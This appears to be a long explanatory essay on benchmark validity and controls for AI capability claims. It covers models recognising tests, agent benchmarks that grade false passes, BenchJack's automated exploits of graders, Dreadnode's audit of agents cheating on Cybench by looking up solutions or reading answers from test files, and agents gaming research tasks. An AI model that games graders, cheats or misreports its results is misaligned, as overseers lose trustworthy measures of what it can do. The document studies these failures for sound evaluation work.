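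Thirty-seven open models were first asked whether chat transcripts came from tests. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's prompts, the highest score in 32 runs was 0.622. Gemma-2-9B scored 0.676 on the transcripts but 0.508 on these prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 0.644 to 0.491. Both models labeled nearly every prompt in a test format as a test, as the standard probe had.

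Even the score of 0.622 may not reflect any recognition of tests. It came from a model with only a billion parameters, and another model scored 0.329, which is further from 0.5 in the other direction. Response tendencies unrelated to a prompt's purpose can evidently move a score far from chance, and the best of 32 runs may just be the one where those tendencies happened to raise the score.

Nayan and colleagues also trained probes on other data and ran them on Devbunova's prompts. In ten Gemma models, the best layer scored between 0.63 and 0.75, and the average over all layers was between 0.46 and 0.60. The best-layer scores are higher than those for the models' own answers, but choosing the best of 25 or more layers after seeing the results favours layers that scored well by chance.

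Nayan and colleagues nevertheless argue that models represent the difference between tests and ordinary use independently of format. Their main evidence comes from altered questions about whether a model is under its developers' oversight. The alterations lowered Gemma-2-9B's accuracy from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, while a probe trained on the original questions kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. They conclude that the alterations damaged the model's answers but not its internal representation.

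The alterations are too mild to show this. In the three versions with probe results, the researchers added the same text before or after every question and left the question unchanged, so the probe could still use any difference in format between the two kinds of question. They also made a version that reworded the questions, which would have been a better test, but they don't report this probe's score on it. Two of the three additions told the model it was being tested, which may be why Gemma then classified more of the everyday prompts as tests.

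Across the models, scores for recognising chat transcripts were almost unrelated to scores on Devbunova's prompts (rank correlation −0.18) and to probe scores (−0.11). Nayan and colleagues take this as evidence that test recognition is several separate abilities. Correlations this weak would also appear if there were only one ability and some of the measures mostly picked up format.

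## Agent benchmarks passed without doing the task

An agent is a language model inside software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files or clicking through a website. An agent benchmark gives the agent a task, tools and an environment, such as a copy of a shop's database. When the agent stops, a program called the grader checks the result and records a pass or a fail. The grader may run tests on the agent's code, search its final message for an expected phrase, compare the database with a reference copy, or use another language model to judge the result.

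In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) set out two conditions for taking a pass as evidence of a capability. An agent should be able to complete the task if and only if it has that capability ("task validity"), and the grader should record a pass if and only if the agent completed the task ("outcome validity"). They turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

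### How a false pass arises

The simplest false pass occurs when the correct outcome is to change nothing. An agent that never starts the task also changes nothing, so it gets the same grade as one that considered the task and decided not to act.

Other tasks require real work, but the grader checks it loosely. KernelBench asks agents to write fast code for graphics processors and compares the code's output with that of a correct program on random inputs. These inputs varied in value but not in shape or memory layout, so code that would fail on other layouts could pass. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this raised the share of programs counted as correct by 31 percentage points.

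An agent may also be able to find the answer in a file the benchmark's makers forgot to remove or on a public website. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix real software bugs. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the original fix from the project's history. Without those answers, it would have scored about 61%.

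Finally, the agent may be able to influence the grader. Agents in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of programming jobs, had access to its tests, and Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% without completing any of the jobs. An agent that can alter the tests doesn't need to find the right answer, unlike the models that solved Ren and colleagues' science problems by trial and error.

### An agent that returns nothing

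τ-bench tests agents as customer service staff for an airline and an online shop. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's rules. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. These requests make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that returns nothing therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

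The GPT-4o agent was not necessarily worse at customer service than an agent that does nothing. It would have scored at least 38% if it had passed every task where nothing should change, so it must have failed some of them, presumably by making changes it shouldn't have. But it may also have completed bookings, which an agent that does nothing never could. Separate scores for the two kinds of task would show how it did on each, which the total score doesn't.

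Removing the forbidden requests would make the test worse, because refusing them is part of the task. A better fix would pair each one with a nearly identical request that the rules allow, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. Kosinski's control stories similarly prevent a solver from passing by always predicting a false belief.

In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (September 2026) ran an empty record through τ-bench's official grader, and it passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks. That rate, 4.3%, is slightly below Zhu and colleagues' 6%. The two teams may have counted different things. Zhu and colleagues counted tasks designed to be impossible, while Zhang and colleagues counted tasks that require neither a database change nor a particular reply.

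On either count, the retail half of τ-bench has a much smaller problem than the airline half. Zhang and colleagues also tested the retail grader by changing either one database entry or the final answer in the record of a successful run, and each change lowered the score from 1 to 0. A do-nothing baseline can therefore discredit one part of a benchmark but have little effect on another.

### The Berkeley audits

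An agent that does nothing is an untuned baseline. Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built a system called BenchJack to find tuned baselines automatically. They applied it to ten benchmarks in May 2026. A Berkeley audit in April had also produced near-perfect scores on most of the benchmarks it covered.

BenchJack uses an AI coding agent to read a benchmark's code, list its flaws and write a program that scores as high as possible without solving any tasks. The program must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only the information and actions available to a model in an ordinary run.

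These programs completed none of the tasks but got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and OSWorld, which developers regularly use to compare new models. They scored below 90% on the tenth, AgentBench. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore not enough by itself to establish that an agent can do the tasks.

BenchJack reported 219 flaws. Most affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and the few that affected every task caused most of the harm. These typically arose because the agent and the grader shared an environment, or because the grader trusted output that the agent could have changed. Counting flaws is therefore a poor way to compare benchmarks, since one grader that the agent can access may matter more than a hundred faulty tasks.

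Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the flaws. The original exploits stopped working on almost every benchmark, but when the researchers ran BenchJack again, it found new ones. Only four of the repairs had cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. Their basic designs rely too much on things the agent controls, which small code changes couldn't fix.

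The four benchmarks with better designs were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds of attack and repair, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks in each, and none in WebArena or OSWorld. Those two may still have flaws that BenchJack didn't find. Because the repairs were made in response to BenchJack's attacks, an auditor built differently would be a better test of them.

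### What agents did in recorded runs

BenchJack's scores show that a benchmark can be gamed, but, as with the shortcuts in reading tests, they don't show how any particular model got its score. BenchJack had instructions to look for flaws and could read the benchmark's code, while a model taking the test is supposed to be working on the task and may never see the grader.

Researchers can often find out directly how an agent passed a task by reading the record of its searches, commands and file changes. This is harder with a model that guesses the answer to an X-ray question from the question's wording, because the guess leaves little trace.

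*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports on 1,518 agent runs that the security company Dreadnode checked for cheating. Kouremetis ran 22 models on each of 23 hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark, under three prompts. In each challenge, an agent has to exploit a weakness in a program to recover a hidden piece of text. A language model and a pattern-matching program both checked the record of each run, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

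Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. So 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, mostly by looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the test's own files. Some models' pass rates were up to five times the rates at which they solved tasks without cheating.

Calling some of this "cheating" is debatable, because the ordinary prompt allowed web search and didn't prohibit looking up solutions. Whether lookups were allowed matters for judging if the models misbehaved, but much less for judging if they can hack, because finding a published solution isn't evidence of hacking ability either way.

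The other two prompts are better evidence about behaviour. One told the models not to look up the answer, and the harsher one listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Models cheated or tried to cheat in 33.0% of runs under the ordinary prompt and 8.5% under the harsher one. Eight models still got passes by cheating under the harsher prompt, and four cheated more when warned.

The 26.1% probably underestimates what the models could do by themselves, because the audit removes every pass in which a model looked up a solution, even though the model might have succeeded without it. The clean pass rate under the harsher prompt would be a better guide, since models would have more reason to attempt the work.

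Dreadnode's rate of 37.1% is also far higher than earlier ones. Kouremetis cites one audit that found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs and another that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. He points out that the second ignored failed attempts, but his own figure also covers only successful runs, so this can't explain the gap. Dreadnode gave its agents web search, which may explain much of it. If so, the 37.1% rate applies only to Cybench with an open internet connection.

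Cheating can have an even larger effect on a summary statistic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating runs counted as failures and over 270 hours when they counted as successes. When a model passes nearly everything, the point at which it would fail half the time lies far beyond the longest tasks, so reclassifying a few runs can move the estimate a long way. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and this includes the 270-hour figure.

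Graders also reject successful runs. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They judged that 16 were successes and that another seven were impossible because the task was broken, together 15.3% of the runs. One of the broken tasks, from OSWorld, was a question about the battery of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

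If an agent passes 40% of a benchmark and 10.7% of its failures are really successes, its score is about six points too low. Dong and colleagues checked only failures, so their audit can't show whether false passes would offset this error. An audit of passes alone would miss false failures, so it can only lower scores.

### The model and the software around it

Even a real success may not be due to the model. The software around a model, often called a harness or scaffold, controls the model's input and tools, and it may do part of the task itself.

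Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, which requires an agent to download trade records page by page from an unreliable source, remove duplicates, and submit a clean set. Agents built on Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, but a script with no language model scored 96.8. The standard harness automatically retried failed downloads, removed duplicates, and submitted the result, which left almost none of the task to the models.

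The grader was also faulty because it checked that the submission was tidy and matched its own description, but never compared the records with the correct ones. A set of 2,345 invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set, and an empty file with tidy documentation scored 0.648.

Fixing only the harness or only the grader wasn't enough. Zhang and colleagues ran seven models with each combination of harness and grader on a task with duplicate records. With the standard harness, all seven submitted identical files, so even a better grader gave them equal scores. With the repaired harness, the models did the work themselves, but the old grader gave Llama-3.3-70B 0.523 for completely wrong submissions and GPT-5 only 0.768 for perfect ones. With both repaired, four models scored 1, GPT-4o scored 0.4 and the other two scored 0.

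The repaired scores don't measure judgement alone, either, because the models now had to write out every record in their submission. Llama downloaded most of the rows in a related test but submitted an empty file in this one, which Zhang and colleagues call a clerical failure rather than a bad decision. Giving models more of the work reveals more differences between them, but some of those differences may have little to do with the capability being tested.

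In another of their experiments, they gave agents a limited number of download requests and, in one condition, cut the limit midway. Three models retrieved fewer records after the cut, by 0.046 to 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1. A fixed rule that always retried dropped by 0.096. With no requests to spare, every failed download meant one fewer page whatever the agent did, so most of the loss came from the lower limit rather than from models coping badly with growing pressure.

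Zhang and colleagues also ran 15 of τ-bench's retail tasks with each of the benchmark's four harnesses, changing nothing else. GPT-4o's score ranged from 0.400 to 0.667. It tied for first among three models under one harness and came last under another. However, these are differences of a few tasks, and when they repeated one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs without changing anything, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867. The experiment suggests that harnesses matter here but is too small to measure by how much.

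A larger gap appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments with no instructions, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which it uses for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in context during a long run.

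Neither score is a false pass. The 99.9% measures what Astra can do with that software, which matters to customers who have both. The 62.7% is better for comparing models because each is tested with the same software. The extra 37 points come from the combination, so they can't be credited to Astra alone. Testing several other models with OpenAI's features would help show how much the software contributes by itself.

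A program without a language model can also make some progress on games of this kind. The winning entry in the 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3, a small neural network that learned by trial and error which actions changed the screen, scored about 12.6%. The preview used a smaller set of games, so this score isn't a baseline for Astra's scores. To get one, researchers would have to run such a program on the same games under the same scoring rules.

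### Automated research and tuning alone

Developers increasingly present coding agents as automated researchers. Evidence for this often comes from tasks in which an agent has to improve a published machine-learning model. A sceptic could reply that almost any model improves with enough computing time spent adjusting its settings, such as the learning rate. An automatic search can do this without any scientific ideas.

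In October 2026, Zhong, Li and colleagues tested this explanation in *Automating ML for Science*. They first had to stop agents from gaming the tasks. In a pilot, an agent severely gamed five of 12 tasks, for example by reporting results on a favourable part of the test data, changing the measure of success, or writing the answers into its program. For the main study, they kept the test data from the agents, had a separate agent do the scoring, and had another audit every run. The auditors found no gaming. Claude Opus 4.6 was both the usual auditor and one of the agents tested, but models from other companies agreed with it on the runs they rechecked.

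The main study covered 20 scientific benchmarks, on subjects from brain scans to dark matter. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the published models by 10.4% on average, the largest gain among the four agents. Two benchmarks, Mars-Bench and PFDelta, accounted for more than half of that average.

For the baseline, the same agent had the same 12 hours and eight processors, but could only run automatic searches over the existing settings. It couldn't change the model's structure or training objective.

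| Benchmark | Had the original researchers tuned the model? | Gain from tuning alone (%) | Gain with any change allowed, mean of four runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT | yes | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| DART-Eval | no | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| TIDMAD | no | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| CheMixHub | yes | 1.4 | 11.6 |
| Mars-Bench | yes | 4.3 | 45.9 |
| PFDelta | yes | 4.6 | 47.9 |

Tuning recovered nearly half of the agent's gain on DART-Eval and TIDMAD, and about a tenth on CheMixHub, Mars-Bench and PFDelta. ATAT's gain is too small and variable to divide this way. Zhong and colleagues conclude that tuning accounts for only a small fraction of what the agent achieved.

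That is fair for the largest gains, but tuning may explain more of the typical gain than the table suggests. The original researchers had left the settings fixed for only two of the six benchmarks, DART-Eval and TIDMAD, which therefore had the most to gain from a search. Across the whole study, the settings had been left fixed for half of the 20 starting models.

The baseline separates tuning from other kinds of change, but it still relies on a language model, because the agent set up the searches. To measure what the language model adds to tuning, researchers would need to run the same searches with an ordinary script.

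An agent can beat this baseline through further tuning, without doing research. On Mars-Bench, much of the gain came from replacing an image-recognition model with another well-known one. Zhong and colleagues attribute almost all the gains to standard engineering tricks rather than scientific insight. A more demanding baseline would apply a fixed list of such tricks, including newer models, longer training and averaging several models, to every benchmark.

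The best candidate for an insight by the agent is on PFDelta, which is about predicting how electricity flows through a power grid. In two of the four runs, the agent found a less obvious way to build the physics into the training, and the gains were 64.4% and 65.3%. The other two runs gained 32.5% and 29.4% without this idea, so about half of the improvement didn't depend on it.

Zhong and colleagues also instructed agents to review the literature, try bolder ideas and check their progress every hour. With these instructions, Claude Opus's average gain nearly doubled to 20.1%, and its gain on PFDelta rose to 91.0%. Some of that improvement is due to the people who wrote the instructions, just as some of Astra's 99.9% is due to its harness.

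PFDelta can also be solved by a simpler method. The grids in the original task are small enough for a standard numerical solver to solve exactly, and the benchmark doesn't penalise slow answers. Zhong and colleagues note that an agent could get a near-perfect score just by calling such a solver. The run that gained 91.0% did something close to this, refining the trained model's prediction with the power-flow equations. For a later three-day experiment, the team switched to a much larger grid and penalised slow answers, but they kept the original scoring for the main results.

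## What the cases have in common and how to build the control

In each of the seven cases, researchers compared a claimed ability with a cheaper explanation of the same score.

| Case | Claim | Rival explanation | Control | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading tests | Models work out what a premise implies | Cues in the hypothesis; words that both sentences share | Hide the premise; write items where shared words mislead | RoBERTa's answers usually changed with the premise. BERT failed most items where shared words misled. |
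| Chest X-rays | A model reads X-rays better than radiology residents | Patterns in the wording of the questions | Train a text-only model on the questions | The lead over the residents no longer supports the claim. On other benchmarks, images did raise models' scores. |
| Room videos | Models judge size and number from video | Typical sizes and counts | Fit a blind model to the test; cut every frame that shows the object | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro usually gave a count of zero for a missing object. Models trained for spatial tasks rarely did. |
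| False beliefs | Models track what characters believe | A memorised plot; word associations | Alter the story so that the answer reverses | GPT-4 failed many alterations but did well when the story stated what the character recognised. |
| Centaur | A model predicts people's choices because it understands their task | Continuing the pattern of earlier choices | Remove the instructions; mask what people saw | Its predictions depended partly on what people saw. Whether it uses the instructions is still unclear. |
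| Activations | Models observe their own states and recognise tests | The text gives away the label; tests have a distinctive format | Predict the label from the words alone; put everyday requests in a test format | Models detected some injected concepts, perhaps only as something odd. Much of the evidence for test recognition reflected format. |
| Agents | A pass means that the agent did the task | Loose or exposed graders; help from the surrounding software | Submit nothing; attack the grader; replace the model with a script | WebArena and OSWorld resisted attack after repairs. Tuning alone explained little of the largest gains in automated research. |

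Many of the shortcuts came from how the tests were made. SNLI's workers wrote hypotheses of all three kinds from the same short instructions, and GPT-4o wrote the X-ray questions without the X-rays. Anyone who knows how a test was made therefore has a good idea where to look for a shortcut.

The most informative controls all used items on which the rival explanation predicted a particular wrong answer, such as the sentences with swapped subjects and objects that BERT got wrong.

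### Building the control

A testable claim names the input or process that the system needs. "This model is good at spatial reasoning" doesn't identify anything to remove, but if the claim is "this model estimates lengths from the video", researchers can remove the video. They can then list the other ways the system could get the right answer, such as from the question's wording, the answer options, its earlier training, the software around it or the grader.

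A test may also measure a real ability other than the one in its name. This rival explanation for a high score is easy to overlook because it involves no trick. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for this by ranking 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two tests of the same ability should rank the models similarly, and tests of different abilities should agree less. For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, tests labelled as measuring different abilities often agreed as closely as tests with the same label. In some cases, tests with the same answer format agreed more closely than tests labelled as measuring the same ability. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, was closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias test that developers report when they release a model.

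These correlations are only suggestive, because the open models alone ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. Larger models tend to do better at most things, so two tests could produce similar rankings even if they measure different abilities. Comparing models of similar overall strength would be more informative.

For each rival, researchers build the best solver they can that lacks the target mechanism. They also report the budget, meaning how many labelled examples the solver had, how large it was and how many settings they tried. Without the budget, readers can't tell whether a low score means that the test has no such shortcut or that the researchers didn't look hard for one. Scoring the solver at several budgets, say with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, also helps. If its score is still rising at 10,000, more examples would probably raise it further.

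One kind of solver is rarely enough, since the random forest found more on one of the two spatial benchmarks and the language model found more on the other. The solver must also lack the mechanism being tested, which is why the small Qwen models that learned to answer false-belief questions couldn't serve as a baseline.

Only the solver's score on held-out items counts. Items with a common source, such as questions about the same room, should stay on the same side of the split. Researchers also need separate items for choosing the solver's settings, because the best score from 20 runs on the test items will be partly luck. Even without that selection, a solver that gets 60% of 1,000 items right has a margin of error of about three points, so a system that scores 62% may not be better.

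The next step is to ablate the target mechanism in the system itself. If the claim is right, performance should fall on the items that need that mechanism. Researchers also have to check that performance on unrelated items doesn't fall, since an ablation that damages the whole system would lower every score. One such check is to remove a random component of the same size, as Steele and colleagues did. Randomly removing questions served the same purpose for the pruned video test, as control tasks do for probes.

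Researchers then add items that the rival heuristic gets wrong. The best way to make one is to change an ordinary item as little as possible, so that difficulty and length stay about the same. The test should include both versions, because a model that always gave the unexpected answer would pass a test with only altered items.

Finally, before seeing the system's results, they fix the main score, the groups of items to compare, how to treat refusals and how large a lead would matter. These choices can decide the outcome, as the treatment of cheating runs did in METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. A good plan also states which results would count against the claim and which would count against the rival.

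### Two systems with the same score

Suppose a heuristic solves 600 of 1,000 four-option items, and two systems solve 700 each.

| | Of the 600 items the heuristic solves | Of the 400 it misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 560 (93%) | 140 (35%) | 700 |
| System B | 420 (70%) | 280 (70%) | 700 |

The total scores don't show how each system's results relate to the heuristic's. System A does very well on items the heuristic solves and not much better than guessing on the rest. For system B, knowing whether the heuristic solved an item doesn't help predict the result.

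A common way to compare two solvers on the same items is McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar. It uses only the items on which one solver is right and the other wrong. If b is the number that only the system solves and c is the number that only the heuristic solves, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

This is the version without continuity correction, a small adjustment for the fact that counts are whole numbers. If the two solvers were equally accurate, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The results here are

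A: (140 − 40)² / (140 + 40) = 10,000 / 180 ≈ 56

B: (280 − 180)² / (280 + 180) = 10,000 / 460 ≈ 22

Both leads are far too large to be due to chance, but A has the larger statistic even though it adds less where the heuristic fails. The difference between the totals, b − c, is 100 for both systems, so only b + c varies. It is smaller for A because A differs from the heuristic on fewer items. For a given lead, the statistic is therefore larger when a system matches the heuristic more closely.

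McNemar's test correctly measures how confident one can be that the system's total is really higher. A lead of 100 is less likely to be luck when two solvers agree on nearly everything else. But the test's result is the wrong number for deciding whether a system can do something the heuristic can't.

The 400 items that the heuristic missed are more useful for that. Guessing would solve about 100 of them, so A solves 40 more than a guesser and B solves 180 more. A's extra 40 are unlikely to be luck, because a guesser's score would typically vary by only about nine. But a slightly better heuristic might explain them, just as one extra noun helped the hypothesis-only baseline on SNLI.

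The 600 items the heuristic got right may include many lucky guesses. A solver that recognised a cue in 467 items and guessed on the rest would also get about 600 right, 133 of them by luck. Retraining the heuristic from several starting points and averaging the results would reduce this problem. The 400 missed items may also be harder for every solver, or include more mistakes in the answer key, in which case even a capable system would do worse on them.

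A's results don't prove that it lacks the ability, either. Suppose it gave the heuristic's answer on 58% of items, whether or not that answer was right, and solved 84% of the others properly. It would then get

0.58 + 0.42 × 0.84 ≈ 93% where the heuristic is right

0.42 × 0.84 ≈ 35% where the heuristic is wrong

which matches the table. On this account, A is better than B at the real task whenever it attempts it. Items without any cue for the heuristic could settle the matter. A system like this should solve about 84% of them, while one that had only a slightly better heuristic should do little better than guess.

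### A fixed preference that passes a one-sided test

In February 2026 a question about a car wash spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? The four chatbots in the original post all recommended walking, although the car has to be there. In a follow-up test of 53 models, only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

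A model that recommends driving may have noticed the hidden constraint, or it may just favour driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a test made up of such questions can't distinguish the two, because the same kind of answer is right every time. They paired each question with one in which the constraint is absent. For example, if the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, walking is the better choice.

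Their main test, CORE-100, has 100 pairs that differ by only a few words. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" is enough to remove the constraint. Five people judged each version, and Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action each time and the edit reversed it. They then measured a model's selectivity as

S = p(cautious action | constraint present) − p(cautious action | constraint absent)

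The cautious action is the one that respects the constraint, such as driving to the car wash. A model that always chooses it scores 100% on the one-sided test, but its selectivity is 1 − 1 = 0 and its accuracy over both versions is 50%.

| Solver | Cautious action, constraint present (%) | Cautious action, constraint absent (%) | Accuracy over both versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 93.8 |
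| DeepSeek R1 | 96 | 12 | 92.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 80.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 70.5 |
| Human raters | 96 | 10 | 93.3 |
| Always cautious | 100 | 100 | 50.0 |

The one-sided score was 4 to 11 points too high for all ten models in the study. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on it but fourth over both versions, though the uncertainty ranges of the top five overlap, so their order isn't firmly established. All ten also scored well above 50%, so a fixed preference can't explain most of their answers, only a smaller error that raised their one-sided scores.

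Taking the cautious option when nothing requires it may also be more a matter of taste than a mistake, and the raters did it 10% of the time. The raters' score is probably a little too high, since Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the items.

Across the pairs, the models did worst on constraints like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. They chose the right action 73% of the time, compared with 92–100% for other kinds of constraints. When Li and colleagues added a clause stating the requirement, such as that the couch was too heavy to carry, the weaker models improved. An irrelevant clause of similar length about the couch's cover made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the information, not the extra words.

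In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models favoured walking over driving. For a car wash 100 metres away, six favoured walking. GPT-OSS-120B correctly favoured driving, but its preference still varied with distance in much the same way as when the destination was a coffee shop. Li and colleagues conclude that it was right mainly because its preference for walking was weak to begin with.

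This holds GPT-OSS-120B to a stricter standard than the paired test does. The model preferred to drive to the car wash at every distance and to walk to the coffee shop at distances up to 200 metres, as a selective model should. A person who understood the constraint might also feel surer about driving when the car wash was farther away.

A one-sided test can also mislead people about improvements. Telling GPT-5.4 to start by listing the necessary conditions raised its score by nine points on an earlier set of 500 prompts. On the matched pairs, the same instruction slightly lowered its selectivity, by 0.04. The earlier set included versions without the constraint, but only four of the 100 pairs that Li and colleagues checked were close matches. Llama 4 Scout's overall score on that set rose by about seven points, while its score on the prompts with a constraint fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

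Li and colleagues planned 12 comparisons of instructions on the matched pairs before collecting the results, and only one showed a reliable gain. Without that plan, they could have reported the one success and left out the other 11. They changed one rule during the study, lowering the minimum rating for how natural a question sounded, because the original minimum would have excluded every scenario that met the other criteria. They recorded the change and based it only on the human ratings, so it couldn't favour any model.

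Their check on automated grading is a warning for anyone who builds matched items. When they gave a GPT-5.4 grader a description of the constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in the versions where the constraint was absent. It made no errors when they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response.

### How often benchmark makers run such checks

Comparing AI systems with simple methods is an old idea. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the best AI systems couldn't beat "dumb" statistical methods on a US defence agency's speech benchmark in 1987, which helped cause a long slump in AI funding.

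Checks on what a benchmark measures are still far from universal. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the papers, 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did, 32.4% included a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

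Even these figures may be too favorable. The evidence counted in the 53.4% could be as slight as the makers' suggestion that their design better captured what users wanted. A human baseline usually can't serve as a control, because a control needs a solver that lacks the ability being tested, and most people have it. The percentages are also approximate, because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately.

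None of these figures measures the share of benchmarks that have a tuned heuristic. The closest evidence is from NeuroQA, which reviewed medical benchmarks and found that none reported a text-only baseline alongside its overall accuracy.

Bean and colleagues recommend a related control for scores that are too low. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a particular output format, which a model may get wrong even if it knows the answer. They suggest testing formatting separately and allowing retries. The same applies to a reasoning test that also requires factual knowledge.

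For agents, Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 evaluation papers and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. He chose the papers to cover particular kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. When a benchmark's only grader is a fixed program, there is no second grader to compare it with, so running an agent that does nothing is a more direct check.

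### Hardt on rankings and scores

Quanta Magazine describes the computer scientist Moritz Hardt as believing that AI benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable." In an earlier essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he argues that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, not the scores.

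His best evidence comes from ImageNet, a photo-recognition benchmark that dominated the field in the 2010s. Models that did better on it generally did better on other image sets too. Researchers also built ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset made from noisy web data that matches ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures, unlike rankings, don't carry over even between similar datasets.

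Capability claims tend to rest on a system's benchmark score, which is less dependable than a comparison between the system and a baseline heuristic on the same items. The result of that comparison may not hold on another test. A heuristic that exploits one benchmark's quirks should do badly on a benchmark without them, and if the system does badly there too, it probably relied on similar quirks.

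Hardt thinks even rankings have become less reliable for language models. A ranking that combines many tasks is sensitive to irrelevant changes, and adding weak models to a popular benchmark can change the order of the leading ones. Developers also train models on vast amounts of web text, so a worse model may rank higher because its training data happened to include more material like the test. He proposes training every model on the same examples of the task before comparing them.

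*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), which Hardt co-wrote, develops this idea. A single underlying dimension accounted for 85% of the variance in scores across all models, and 93% within one model family. The paper speculates that the smaller dimensions in ordinary scores reflect how much each model had already trained on each kind of task.

Preparing every model on the same examples makes the ranking fairer, but it can make a capability claim harder to support. Every model may also learn the test's shortcuts from those examples, as LLaVA-Video-7B did from questions like those in VSI-Bench. Researchers who prepare models this way should give a blind solver the same examples, to see how much of each model's new score the wording alone could explain.

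## How far the demand for a baseline can be pressed

A critic can always ask for a stronger baseline. The answer key to a test with 1,000 four-option questions fits in 250 bytes, and a program that contained it would score 100% without any ability. If a system had to beat every possible baseline, no test result could support a capability claim.

### A lookup table for conversation

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that could pass an hour-long test without thinking. Its programmers first list every conversation that someone could type in an hour in which one side's replies all make sense, an enormous but finite number. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the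 second sentence of that conversation. After the judge's next message, it does the same with the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block says this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

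Nobody could build such a machine. Block supposes there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences in a conversation, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He didn't need a buildable machine, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, and one conceivable counterexample can refute a definition. But researchers who want to explain a real system's score need a rival explanation based on a method the system could be using.

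Likelihood ratios don't exclude lookup tables by themselves. Take the earlier system that got 70 of 100 questions right, and suppose again that a system with the capability gets each one right with probability 0.75. The probability of its exact record of right and wrong answers is then

0.75⁷⁰ × 0.25³⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻²⁷

A table written afterwards to reproduce that record gives it a probability of 1, which beats the capability by more than 10²⁶ to one. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible records, and nobody could have picked the right table without knowing the results. If every record had been equally likely beforehand, this one would have had a probability of about 7.9 × 10⁻³¹, and the capability would be ahead by about 2,000 to one.

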